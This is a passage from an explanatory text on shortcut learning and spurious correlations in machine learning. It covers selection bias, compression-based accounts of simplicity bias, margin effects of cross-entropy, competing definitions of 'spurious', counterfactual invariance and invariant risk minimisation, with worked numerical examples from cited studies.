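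The remedy depends on how the correlation arose. If it comes from a common cause, researchers can compare cases that share that cause, such as X-rays from one hospital. If the label shaped the text, they can have people write the text first and label it afterwards, as in MPE. If it comes from selection, they need to know something about the cases that were left out.

### When the missing cases can be worked out

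*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) shows when a selected sample can be used to find the probability of a label *y* given a feature *x* in the whole population. The paper adds a node to a causal diagram of the variables to represent whether a case enters the sample. The probability is called recoverable if the diagram and the selected sample together determine it. Without any other data, it is recoverable exactly when selection is independent of the label given *x*. For example, someone who gathers extra sentences containing "not", without looking at their labels, still gets the right share of false sentences among them.

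If the label affects inclusion, no amount of data from the same process can show whether a correlation is real. If a word goes with label 1 in two thirds of the cases in a sample, the word may be uninformative, and the collector may have thrown out half of the examples with label 0. Or the word may go with label 1 two thirds of the time in the world, and the collector may have kept everything. Both worlds produce the same sample, and Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair like this in their proof. If the collector keeps label 1 with probability α and label 0 with probability β, an uninformative feature appears with label 1 in α/(α + β) of cases. Setting α to 1 and β to 1 − *r* gives Gardner and colleagues' formula, 1/(2 − *r*).

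Gardner and colleagues can tell the worlds apart only because they assume that the true share is 0.5. Given that assumption, an observed share of 66.7% implies a rejection rate of one half. But the assumption can be wrong, as it was in their own test on English grammar. The task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. For example, "with forks" belongs to "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", while "with meatballs" would belong to "spaghetti". After the verb "have", a phrase beginning with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. The z-statistic can't show whether this strong correlation is an artifact, but Gardner and colleagues note that it isn't, since English allows the other reading only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions.

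The effect of selection can also be undone if the selection probabilities are known. If the writer rejects exactly half of the drafts with the word and label 0, counting each remaining one twice restores the balance. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that practitioners often can't find out these probabilities. The method also fails for cases that had no chance of being selected. The clinic, for example, has no patients with neither trait, so there is nobody to count more heavily.

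An outside source of data can fill such gaps. If a census shows that 10% of the town has trait A, then the clinic's 1,000 patients with A imply a town of 10,000, and so 8,100 people with neither trait. Bareinboim and colleagues give a general condition. Suppose there is some further variable *c*, such as the website a review came from, and selection no longer depends on the label once *x* and *c* are known. If somebody also knows how *c* is distributed in the population for each value of *x*, then

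P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, in the sample) × P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the values of *c*. Suppose a review containing "sick" is favourable 80% of the time on a gaming site and 10% of the time on a travel site. If 90% of the sampled reviews with the word come from the gaming site, the sample's share is 73%. If the word's uses really divide equally between the two sites, the corrected share is 45%. Counting how often each site uses the word takes no labels, so this outside data can be cheap. The formula still depends on the diagram being right, and within each site the collector must not have favoured one label.

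Bareinboim and colleagues point out that randomised experiments can also have selection bias, since people can still drop out of the sample for reasons connected with the outcome. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) extends the approach to such experiments, again using an outside distribution, but tests the method only in simulations.

For SNLI, nobody has the selection probabilities or an outside population of labelled sentence pairs, so researchers have mostly tried to change the data. One way is to have people edit existing examples and label the results. Gardner and colleagues worked out how this affects a word whose examples have skewed labels. Suppose the word stays in place and 66.7% of its examples have label 1. If the edits flip the label half the time, the edited examples are balanced. If the edits always flip it, 33.3% of the edited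 examples have label 1, which is the same skew in the opposite direction.

In an edited version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits containing a typical word flipped the label 43% of the time, and almost none of the words in the edited set had a detectable skew. In a set of film reviews where every edit flipped the label, the words in the edited reviews were about as skewed as those in the originals.

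## Why a learner that compresses prefers simple cues

Selection and writing habits put cues into a dataset, but most datasets also contain the pattern people wanted a model to learn. The stars and moons in Geirhos and colleagues' dataset differed in shape as well as location, and models trained on SNLI could read the premises. Which pattern a learner uses depends partly on how many bits each rule takes to state and how many examples those bits are spread over.

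### Bits for the rule and bits for the labels

The *minimum description length* principle tells a learner to choose the model with the shortest description length. In a *two-part code*, the sender transmits the model first and then the labels:

total length = bits for the model + N × average bits per label

Here N is the number of labelled examples. *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks* (2023) explains that both parts matter because minimising only the bits for the model would produce a simple network that fits the data badly, while minimising only the bits for the labels would produce one that overfits.

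Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this principle to predict which cues a neural network will rely on. They divide the average bits per label into an unavoidable part and a wasted part. When a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a model that treats it as fair pays 1 bit per toss, of which 0.469 is unavoidable and 0.531 is wasted. The unavoidable part is the same for every model, so it can't affect the choice between them. That leaves

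L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to state the model and D is the number of bits it wastes per label. On a graph with N along the bottom, each model is a straight line that starts at height L and climbs with slope D. The best model for a given amount of data is whichever line is lowest there.

Suppose a simple model has cost L₁ and waste D₁, and a more complex one costs more (L₂) but wastes less (D₂). Setting the two totals equal shows that the complex model gives the shorter message when

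N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

The top of the fraction is the extra cost of stating the complex model, and the bottom is what it saves on each label.

### Three rules for sorting birds

Here are three rules for sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. The background rule checks for water behind the bird. It takes 200 bits to describe and uses 0.5 bits more than necessary to encode each label. The bird rule uses feathers, beak and feet. It takes 5,000 bits to describe and uses 0.1 extra bits per label. The source rule also identifies the website a photograph came from and uses patterns learned from that website's pictures. It takes 50,000 bits to describe and uses no extra bits per label. The table gives each rule's total in bits.

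| Labelled photographs | Background rule | Bird rule | Source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| 12,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,200 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 450,000 | 225,200 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 105,000 | 50,000 |

The learner switches from the background rule to the bird rule at 4,800 / 0.4 = 12,000 labels, and from the bird rule to the source rule at 45,000 / 0.1 = 450,000. With very little data, no rule is worth stating. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and the source rule is always right, a learner without any rule wastes 1 bit per label, so the background rule shortens the total description only after 200 / 0.5 = 400 labels. Marty and colleagues therefore describe memorising a very small dataset as rational.

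More data can therefore make a model abandon a simple shortcut, but still more data from the same websites can lead it to learn a complicated rule that fails on a new website. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can protect a model from learning the complicated rule. This is hard to do in practice, since nobody knows in advance how complex each rule is or how inefficiently it encodes the data.

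A learner may also never prefer the bird rule, however much data it has. If the source rule took fewer than 6,200 bits to encode, the learner would switch directly from the background rule to the source rule as the data grew. This could plausibly happen where sources are easy to recognise, as they were for the network that distinguished NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai's almost without error.

The mix of data also affects when the learner switches rules. If the collectors added enough land birds on beaches and ducks on lawns to raise the background rule's waste from 0.5 to 0.9, the learner would switch to the bird rule after 6,000 labels instead of 12,000.

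Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has a similar effect, because a network already trained on varied data needs fewer new bits to state a complex rule. This could help explain why the ImageNet-trained network of Lapuschkin and colleagues ignored the copyright tag on the horse pictures. But pretraining could also reduce the bits needed for the source rule. If it cut the bird rule to 1,000 bits and the source rule to 10,000, the switches would come at 2,000 and 90,000 labels, and the learner would prefer the bird rule over a much narrower range.

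### Digits with colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues made pictures of handwritten digits and trained small networks to classify whether each digit was 5 or more. The pictures came from two artificial environments. In one, high digits were red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some pictures also had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels along the right edge. Each environment had its own set of watermarks.

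In one experiment there were no watermarks, and a quarter of the pictures came from the second environment, so colour matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit always did. In the other, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a rule based on digits to 85% accuracy. Each environment had 50 watermarks. A network that memorised which environment each of the 100 watermarks belonged to could work out the label from the colour, without using the digit.

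Marty and colleagues estimated the complexity of each rule by *prequential coding*, much like the block-by-block code that Perez and colleagues used on MultiNLI. They added up the extra bits that the early labels took above the final rate. For example, if labels take 1 bit each for the first 100, 0.6 for the next 100 and 0.2 from then on, the rule's complexity is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4 = 120 bits. On this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. To measure each cue separately, they shuffled all the others.

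They then trained new networks on the unshuffled pictures, using training sets of many sizes. To find which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time among the test pictures and measured how much accuracy fell. In the first experiment, networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on the digit. In the second experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate sizes, and networks trained on larger sets relied on the watermark.

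The switching points also moved as the formula predicts. Networks dropped colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to adopt the watermarks when there were more of them to memorise. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite result for the watermarks, but the text matches the formula.) Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The result is strong, but the code lengths came from training the same kind of network on each cue separately. The experiment therefore shows that a network's learning curves for single cues predict which cue it will use when they compete, not that the network minimises description length in any more general sense. The match was also imperfect near the switches, where the theory predicts a sudden change but the networks changed gradually, using both cues for a while.

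Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats cues as entirely separate, whereas real cues overlap and a real model can blend them. They used small networks and toy pictures because estimating a code length means training a network from scratch at many dataset sizes.

### Evidence that networks prefer simple rules

A network has no obvious reason to behave like a two-part code. Cross-entropy measures only the bits for the labels, so standard training doesn't penalise complicated rules. Researchers have sometimes added such a penalty. In 1993, for example, Hinton and Van Camp minimised the number of bits needed to encode a network's weights along with its errors. But networks seem to favour simple rules even without this penalty, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*.

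Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates two classes. If all positive examples have a high value of some number and all negative examples a low one, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts. The researchers built datasets in which one number needed a single cut and many others needed four, and each number was enough on its own to give the label. The trained networks used only the simplest number. Scrambling the others, as many as 249, did not change the networks' answers.

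The same happened with pictures that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these pictures perfectly from the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The crossover formula predicts this. If neither rule wastes bits encoding the labels, the complex rule can't save any there, so no amount of data makes up for the extra bits needed to describe it.

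Shah and colleagues also trained networks on inputs that combined a simple number, which indicated the right label only 95% of the time, with seven-band numbers that always indicated it. The networks still relied on the simple number and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed it, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100%, so there was enough data to learn the better rule.

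But a dataset large enough for a network to learn a rule may still be too small for the rule to reduce the total code length. The simple number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples and predicted the label perfectly for the rest, so a network using only that number would need an average of 0.1 bits per label. A network that needs 10,000 labels to learn the seven-band rule might use close to 10,000 bits to encode them, at 1 bit per label while its predictions are no better than chance. The rule would then save 0.1 bits per label, so it would take 100,000 labels to make up for those bits. Shah and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the compression account, although they did not design the experiment to test it.

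Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence comes from partly artificial datasets, because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature. It is much harder to say what counts as one cue in a natural photograph, let alone how simple that cue is.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that when several cues predicted the label equally well, networks tended to choose them in a regular order, for example colour before orientation. It also found that far more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple cues than to complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. If a share 2⁻ᴸ of all settings compute a given function, an efficient code can name that function in about L bits, so simple cues also have shorter codes.

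### How easily a network can extract a cue

The number of cuts in a boundary is only one way to measure simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a cue's *predictivity*, or how often it gives the right label, from its *availability*, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden numbers. One predicted the label 90% of the time, and the other did so equally or less often. They mixed both numbers into a longer input and multiplied the weaker cue by a factor such as 64, which made it larger but no more informative.

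The researchers compared each network's decisions with those of the best possible classifier for the same data. When the weaker cue was available enough, networks could rely more on it than on the more accurate one. This bias was larger in networks with more layers. A purely linear network was almost unbiased, but adding a single layer of ordinary nonlinear units produced the bias.

Size had the same effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable predictor. They also trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the label, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than an ideal classifier's would, even though the bird itself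 predicted the label 99% of the time. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each reduced the problem.

A rule derived for wide two-layer networks predicts which of two cues has more influence. Let *a* be the size of a cue in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, which increases with predictivity. The cue with the larger *a* × μ has more influence. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less accurate cue has more influence once it is about 24% larger. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity studied. The rule therefore indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about how large it is.

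These results complicate the compression account. Multiplying a number by 64 hardly changes how many bits a person would need to write down a rule that uses it, but it changes how quickly a network learns the rule. Marty and colleagues allow for this by using the network itself to measure the number of bits, and they state that the result depends on the learning algorithm. Goodman similarly argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary a person starts with.

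### An objection based on the loss function

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias can't be the whole explanation, because it describes what networks learn early but doesn't explain why they fail to learn a better cue later. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label, which was 1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and had the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

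The two useful cues are equally simple on Shah and colleagues' measure, because each needs only one cut. The model still relied more on the shortcut. It classified every training example correctly, but scored under 40% on a test set in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training for 50,000 passes over the data didn't help.

The cause is that cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow. An example's *margin* is the model's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the model is right and grows as the model becomes more confident. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent therefore eventually heads towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1.

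A learner that prefers small weights favours cues with large values, because they need less weight to have the same effect. Suppose there are only 10 exceptions to the shortcut, and each example contains 1,000 noise numbers. Using the reliable cue alone takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is 0.01. The model can then correct the exceptions by memorising their noise. Raising their ten margins from −1 to 1 takes weights whose squares add up to only about 0.04. These weights also disturb the other examples, and correcting for that raises the total, but it stays well below 1.

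A learner that minimised ordinary description length would use the reliable number instead of the shortcut. Naming one number out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and the reliable one then gives every label with no further bits. With the shortcut, the 1,000 labels would take about 469 bits. The model's choice might still count as compression under a code in which small weights take few bits. But if a theorist adjusts the code to fit whatever a learner does, the claim that learners compress predicts nothing. Marty and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they measured the description lengths separately and then predicted the switch.

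Puli and colleagues also changed the loss function so that it stops rewarding margins beyond a certain size, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear task, a model with equal margins uses only the reliable cue, provided there are more examples than input features. They tested four such losses on real datasets, measuring accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst, such as water birds on land.

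| Dataset | Task | Standard training | Four margin losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

All four losses helped on every dataset, so the loss function is part of the cause. But each figure averages only two runs, and the two standard runs on CelebA differed widely. Even the best models misclassified at least one in six examples from the hardest group. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay also changed the results of standard training by more than 20 points.

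The linear result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are almost unbiased. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues' two classes overlap, so a linear model's weights settle at a fixed best value and a cue's size stops mattering. Puli and colleagues' classes can be separated perfectly, so the weights keep growing.

A simple cue can slow a network's learning of a more complex one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a task where the label depends on whether two numbers differ, so neither number alone predicts it. A third number matches the label in all but a small share of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the third number first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, they barely change its weights,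 so it learns the real rule slowly. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the real rule without the third number.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule if the share of exceptions stays fixed as the inputs grow. This agrees with the crossover formula. A shortcut that fails on 10% of examples wastes 0.47 bits per label, while one that fails on 0.1% wastes 0.011, so replacing the second takes about 41 times as many labels. Unlike an ideal compressor, however, the network also keeps the shortcut and uses separate groups of units for the two rules.

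### When the preference helps

Simplicity bias is also often used to explain why networks do well on new data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this bias as built in, but names shortcut learning as a case where it does harm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that showing a learner has this bias doesn't explain why the bias is good.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested where the simplicity bias is useful. A network's *activation function* is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, is a major source of the bias. They searched for a better function for each of more than 20 datasets. For classifying images, they found almost nothing better than ReLU. The new functions did better on tables of data, and on predicting a digit's value as a quantity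 instead of a category, because they let networks learn more complex rules. With a new function, a network learned one arithmetic task about ten times faster.

Teney and colleagues also used pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with both parts predicting the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance (10%). With a different activation function, the network relied much more on the photographs, though it drifted back to the digits if training went on long enough. However, the researchers found this function by using validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label. They could not have learned which cue to favour from the training pictures alone.

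The preference for simple cues can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model trained on balanced data can do worse on one group than another simply because that group's examples are more complex for it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that the role of this preference differs across kinds of image task.

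### A simple cue still has to be in the data

A preference for simple rules decides between cues that the dataset already contains. It can't make a cue predictive. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model with one core cue and one spurious cue. If the spurious cue agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the model leans on it when

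strength of spurious cue × (2α − 1) > strength of core cue

At α = 0.9, the spurious cue has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core cue, and at α = 0.6 more than 5 times. At α = 0.5 no strength is enough, because the cue is uncorrelated with the label.

The same is true of Marty and colleagues' colours. Suppose the colour rule takes 10 bits to describe, whatever the mix of pictures. If a quarter of the pictures come from the second environment, the rule saves 0.19 bits per label and makes up for its length after about 53 labels. If 40% do, it saves 0.03 bits per label and needs about 340 labels. With an even split, it never makes up for its length.

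Balancing a dataset on one cue doesn't stop combinations of cues from predicting the label. In the watermark experiment, the environments were evenly split, so neither colour nor the watermark alone carried any information about the label. A test like the one Gardner and colleagues ran on single words in SNLI would have flagged neither. Together, the two cues predicted the label exactly, and networks with enough data learned to combine them.

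## What people mean by a spurious correlation

Many researchers would call the link between colour and label in Marty and colleagues' pictures a *spurious correlation*, and would say the same of the copyright tag on the horse photographs, the giveaway words in SNLI and the elephant's skin. The term has several meanings, though, and a cue can be spurious in one sense but not in another.

### Five senses of the word

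In statistics, a correlation is usually called spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both follow the phase of the moon, so they correlate, but changing the tide would not change the light.

The link between how bright the night is and how large the tide is remains stable and useful, even though neither causes the other. Suppose a month has four equally common phases. The full moon brings bright nights and large tides, the new moon brings dark nights and large tides, and the two half moons bring dim nights and small tides. Knowing how bright the night is then tells you whether the tide is large, which removes one bit of uncertainty per night. Chance can also make unconnected things correlate. Bell and Wang's example is moon phase and air pollution,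 whose correlation disappears in a new sample. The statistical sense of "spurious" covers both cases, although only the first correlation is useful for prediction.

Other researchers use "spurious" for a correlation that changes from one setting to another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels in deserts, and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows are on grass in one country's pictures and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies.

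People also call a cue spurious when relying on it isn't the same as doing the task. Reviewers who write "amazing" usually liked the film, both in datasets and elsewhere. But a program that looked only for that word would count "hardly the amazing film I was promised" as praise.

Critics of image classifiers that rely on texture often object that people rely on shape. Bell and Wang doubt that human vision gives a fixed standard, because some findings about visual perception changed when psychologists repeated their studies outside rich Western countries. Developers also often want a system that does better than people, which may mean using cues that people miss.

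Finally, a cue can be harmful. Online abuse often targets minorities, so the name of a minority group predicts abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will penalise harmless posts that mention the group.

### How machine-learning authors use it

Bell and Wang searched for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and classified 287 of them by the reasons their authors gave for objecting to a correlation. Bell and Wang call these reasons *pragmatic frames*.

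| Frame | Bell and Wang's wording: "Models should use correlations that ..." | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | "generalize to unseen data" | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | "are relevant to the task" | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | "are not socially or ethically harmful" | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | "a human would use to perform the same task" | 53 (18%) |

Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. Some papers appear in several rows, and the counts depend on how Bell and Wang interpreted each paper, since authors often defined the term loosely.

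All four frames apply to a pneumonia detector that uses the metal tokens on X-rays. The token has nothing to do with disease, its meaning changes between hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. Not all of them apply to a detector that uses chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs, a cue that generalises across hospitals but is harmful in an emergency department. Bell and Wang also point out that researchers who ask for generalisation rarely say which other data they mean, and no correlation holds in all possible data.

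In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use "spurious" in two senses. They first say that correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shifts, then introduce their formal definition with the statistical sense, correlation without causation. A stable correlation without causation is spurious only in the second sense.

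*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word "spurious" because people apply it to any feature that correlates with a label without causing it, even when the label causes the feature. In SNLI, the label led workers to write words such as "sleeping", so one of the best-known annotation artifacts is not spurious by the statistical definition.

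### Uninformative words and irrelevant words

Under one formal definition, based on Gardner and colleagues' ideal, a word is spurious if it gives any information about the label by itself. Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) tests this definition on "the pizza was amazing", supposing that reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. The definition counts both words as spurious. But it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

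A label is *counterfactually invariant* to a word if replacing the word would never change the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that such a word can still help predict the label. Each sentence consists of a food, a phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Suppose that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of the sentences about sushi are negative. Knowing the food then reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.28 bits, even though swapping the foods would never change a label.

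Suppose "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" are equally common. No single word predicts the label, but swapping "is" for "isn't", or one adjective for the other, always reverses it. Real text is rarely so balanced. If 10% of both positive and negative sentences contain a negation, then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, even if no writer is biased.

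Eisenstein recommends focusing on cues that predict the label even though the label doesn't depend on them, like the food in this example. Finding them requires knowledge of the subject, because word counts alone can't show what would happen if a word changed. But neither test singles out negation. In the toy grammar, "isn't" and "delicious" both affect the label, and a researcher could balance either one. Someone who objects to a model using "not" in inference data, but accepts its use of "delicious" in reviews, needs another reason to treat the two words differently.

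### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to models. A model is counterfactually invariant to a property of the input if changing only that property would not change its prediction. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment.

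Researchers can't observe every altered version of a text, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text:

- A review's text causes readers to vote it helpful or not. If a common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment to votes, an invariant model's predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews.
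- A reviewer's star rating, or the opinion behind it, causes the text. An invariant model's predictions then need to have the same distribution across film genres only among reviews with the same rating.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of romantic comedy and horror reviews, and that 80% of the romantic comedy reviews are positive, compared with 40% of the horror reviews. A model that is always right meets the condition for star ratings, because every positive review gets a positive prediction. It fails the condition for votes, because it predicts "positive" twice as often for the comedies. A model that predicted "positive" equally often for both genres would misclassify at least 20% of the reviews.

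Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. In MultiNLI, the causal direction runs from label to text, because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. The penalty for that direction greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while the other penalty did no better than ordinary training. On product reviews with the same causal direction, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

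It isn't always clear whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation between two students about handwritten digits. One recalls the view that the writer's intention caused the pixels, and the other replies that in most labelling tasks people produce the label by looking at the pixels. In SNLI, the label came first, because workers were told to write a sentence to fit each label.

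Invariance can also be the wrong goal. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant model does not in general have the best worst-case performance, because it may discard information that is useful everywhere. They leave it to the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures to help with that judgement. A cue's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the cue. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name scores about zero on both. The word "not" can be necessary but is often not sufficient. The premise that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts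 "The differential will not grow" but not "The differential will grow", yet adding "not" to other sentences often won't produce a contradiction.

Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may make every feature in language spurious to some degree, since context can always change a feature's effect. The measure also depends on the dataset. Putting "sleeping" into an SNLI hypothesis will usually produce a contradiction, so by this definition the word is not very spurious there, but it would be very spurious in a set of captions about bedrooms.

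How to test a model depends on whether a cue is irrelevant or necessary. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing (2021)* distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Neither test shows whether a model relies on a necessary cue alone. To find out, a tester has to keep the cue and change its surroundings, which can introduce new difficulties.

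Joshi and colleagues compared pairs from HANS and MultiNLI in which the hypothesis shares most or all of its words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs, and RoBERTa scored 56.2% and 93.6%. Some of the failures McCoy and colleagues found may therefore come from constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives. But the MultiNLI pairs could also be too easy, since a model can get many of them right with a second shortcut based on negation.

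### Correlations that hold in every environment

To use any of these definitions, somebody has to suspect a particular cue first. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that finds unstable cues by itself, by comparing *environments*, which are sources or settings of data with their own correlations, such as different hospitals or websites. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a way of representing the input on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

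minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

Here Φ turns the input into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method, IRM, on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is 5 or more. A quarter of the labels were flipped, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses colour should therefore be 80% confident in the first and 90% in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. Shape is equally reliable in both, so IRM should use shape even though colour predicts the training labels more accurately.

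A learner that used a single cue to compress the labels of the pooled pictures would use colour, which takes 0.61 bits per label, against 0.81 for shape. But in a test environment where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, the colour code would take 2.49 bits per label and the shape code still 0.81. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

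The exact IRM condition is hard to enforce, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty based only on whether scaling the model's outputs up or down would reduce the loss in each environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that this practical method can have a higher loss than ordinary training. They reduced the digits problem to two yes-or-no cues. In training, shape was right 90% of the time, and colour 80% or 75%, depending on the environment. When colour was right only 10% of the time, exact IRM had a loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and an idealised form of the practical method 0.38. All three gave the same yes-or-no answers, but colour affected the practical method's confidence most.

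Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear setting, IRM finds the invariant cues only if there are more training environments than environment-specific features. A photograph could have hundreds of such features. They also showed that, in the nonlinear case, a model can incur almost no penalty and match the ideal model in training, yet get nearly everything wrong on data where the correlations reverse.

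Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that computation can also be a limit. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, exhaustive search can sometimes find the invariant cues from a moderate amount of data when no fast algorithm can. They also measure how much the environments differ, and for one kind of shift, halving that difference quadruples the number of examples needed.

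The strength of the shortcut also has to differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are no use, because both follow the same distribution. If the environments were MultiNLI's genres, IRM would probably keep the giveaway words, which predict the label almost as well in unfamiliar genres as in familiar ones. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations (2026)*, which applies IRM to shortcuts in text, builds training sets in which the strength of the shortcut varies. Researchers can do that only for a shortcut they already know about.

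*Against All Likelihood (2026)* extends the idea from cues to facts. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" in a language model's training text makes the model more likely to produce it, and the paper proposes that people recognise a statement as true when it stays the same across information channels. Invariance may not be a reliable sign here either, since the giveaway words in inference data also recur across writers, genres and language models.

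The choice of environments also determines whether an unstable correlation is the same as a non-causal one. Arjovsky and colleagues allow hypothetical environments, even one in which somebody switches off the Sun. They state that a model is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label. Under that rule, brightness is a bad predictor of the tide, because a floodlit harbour is bright at every phase of the moon. If the environments include only dark coasts, the correlation holds and is spurious only in the statistical sense.

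### Six cues compared

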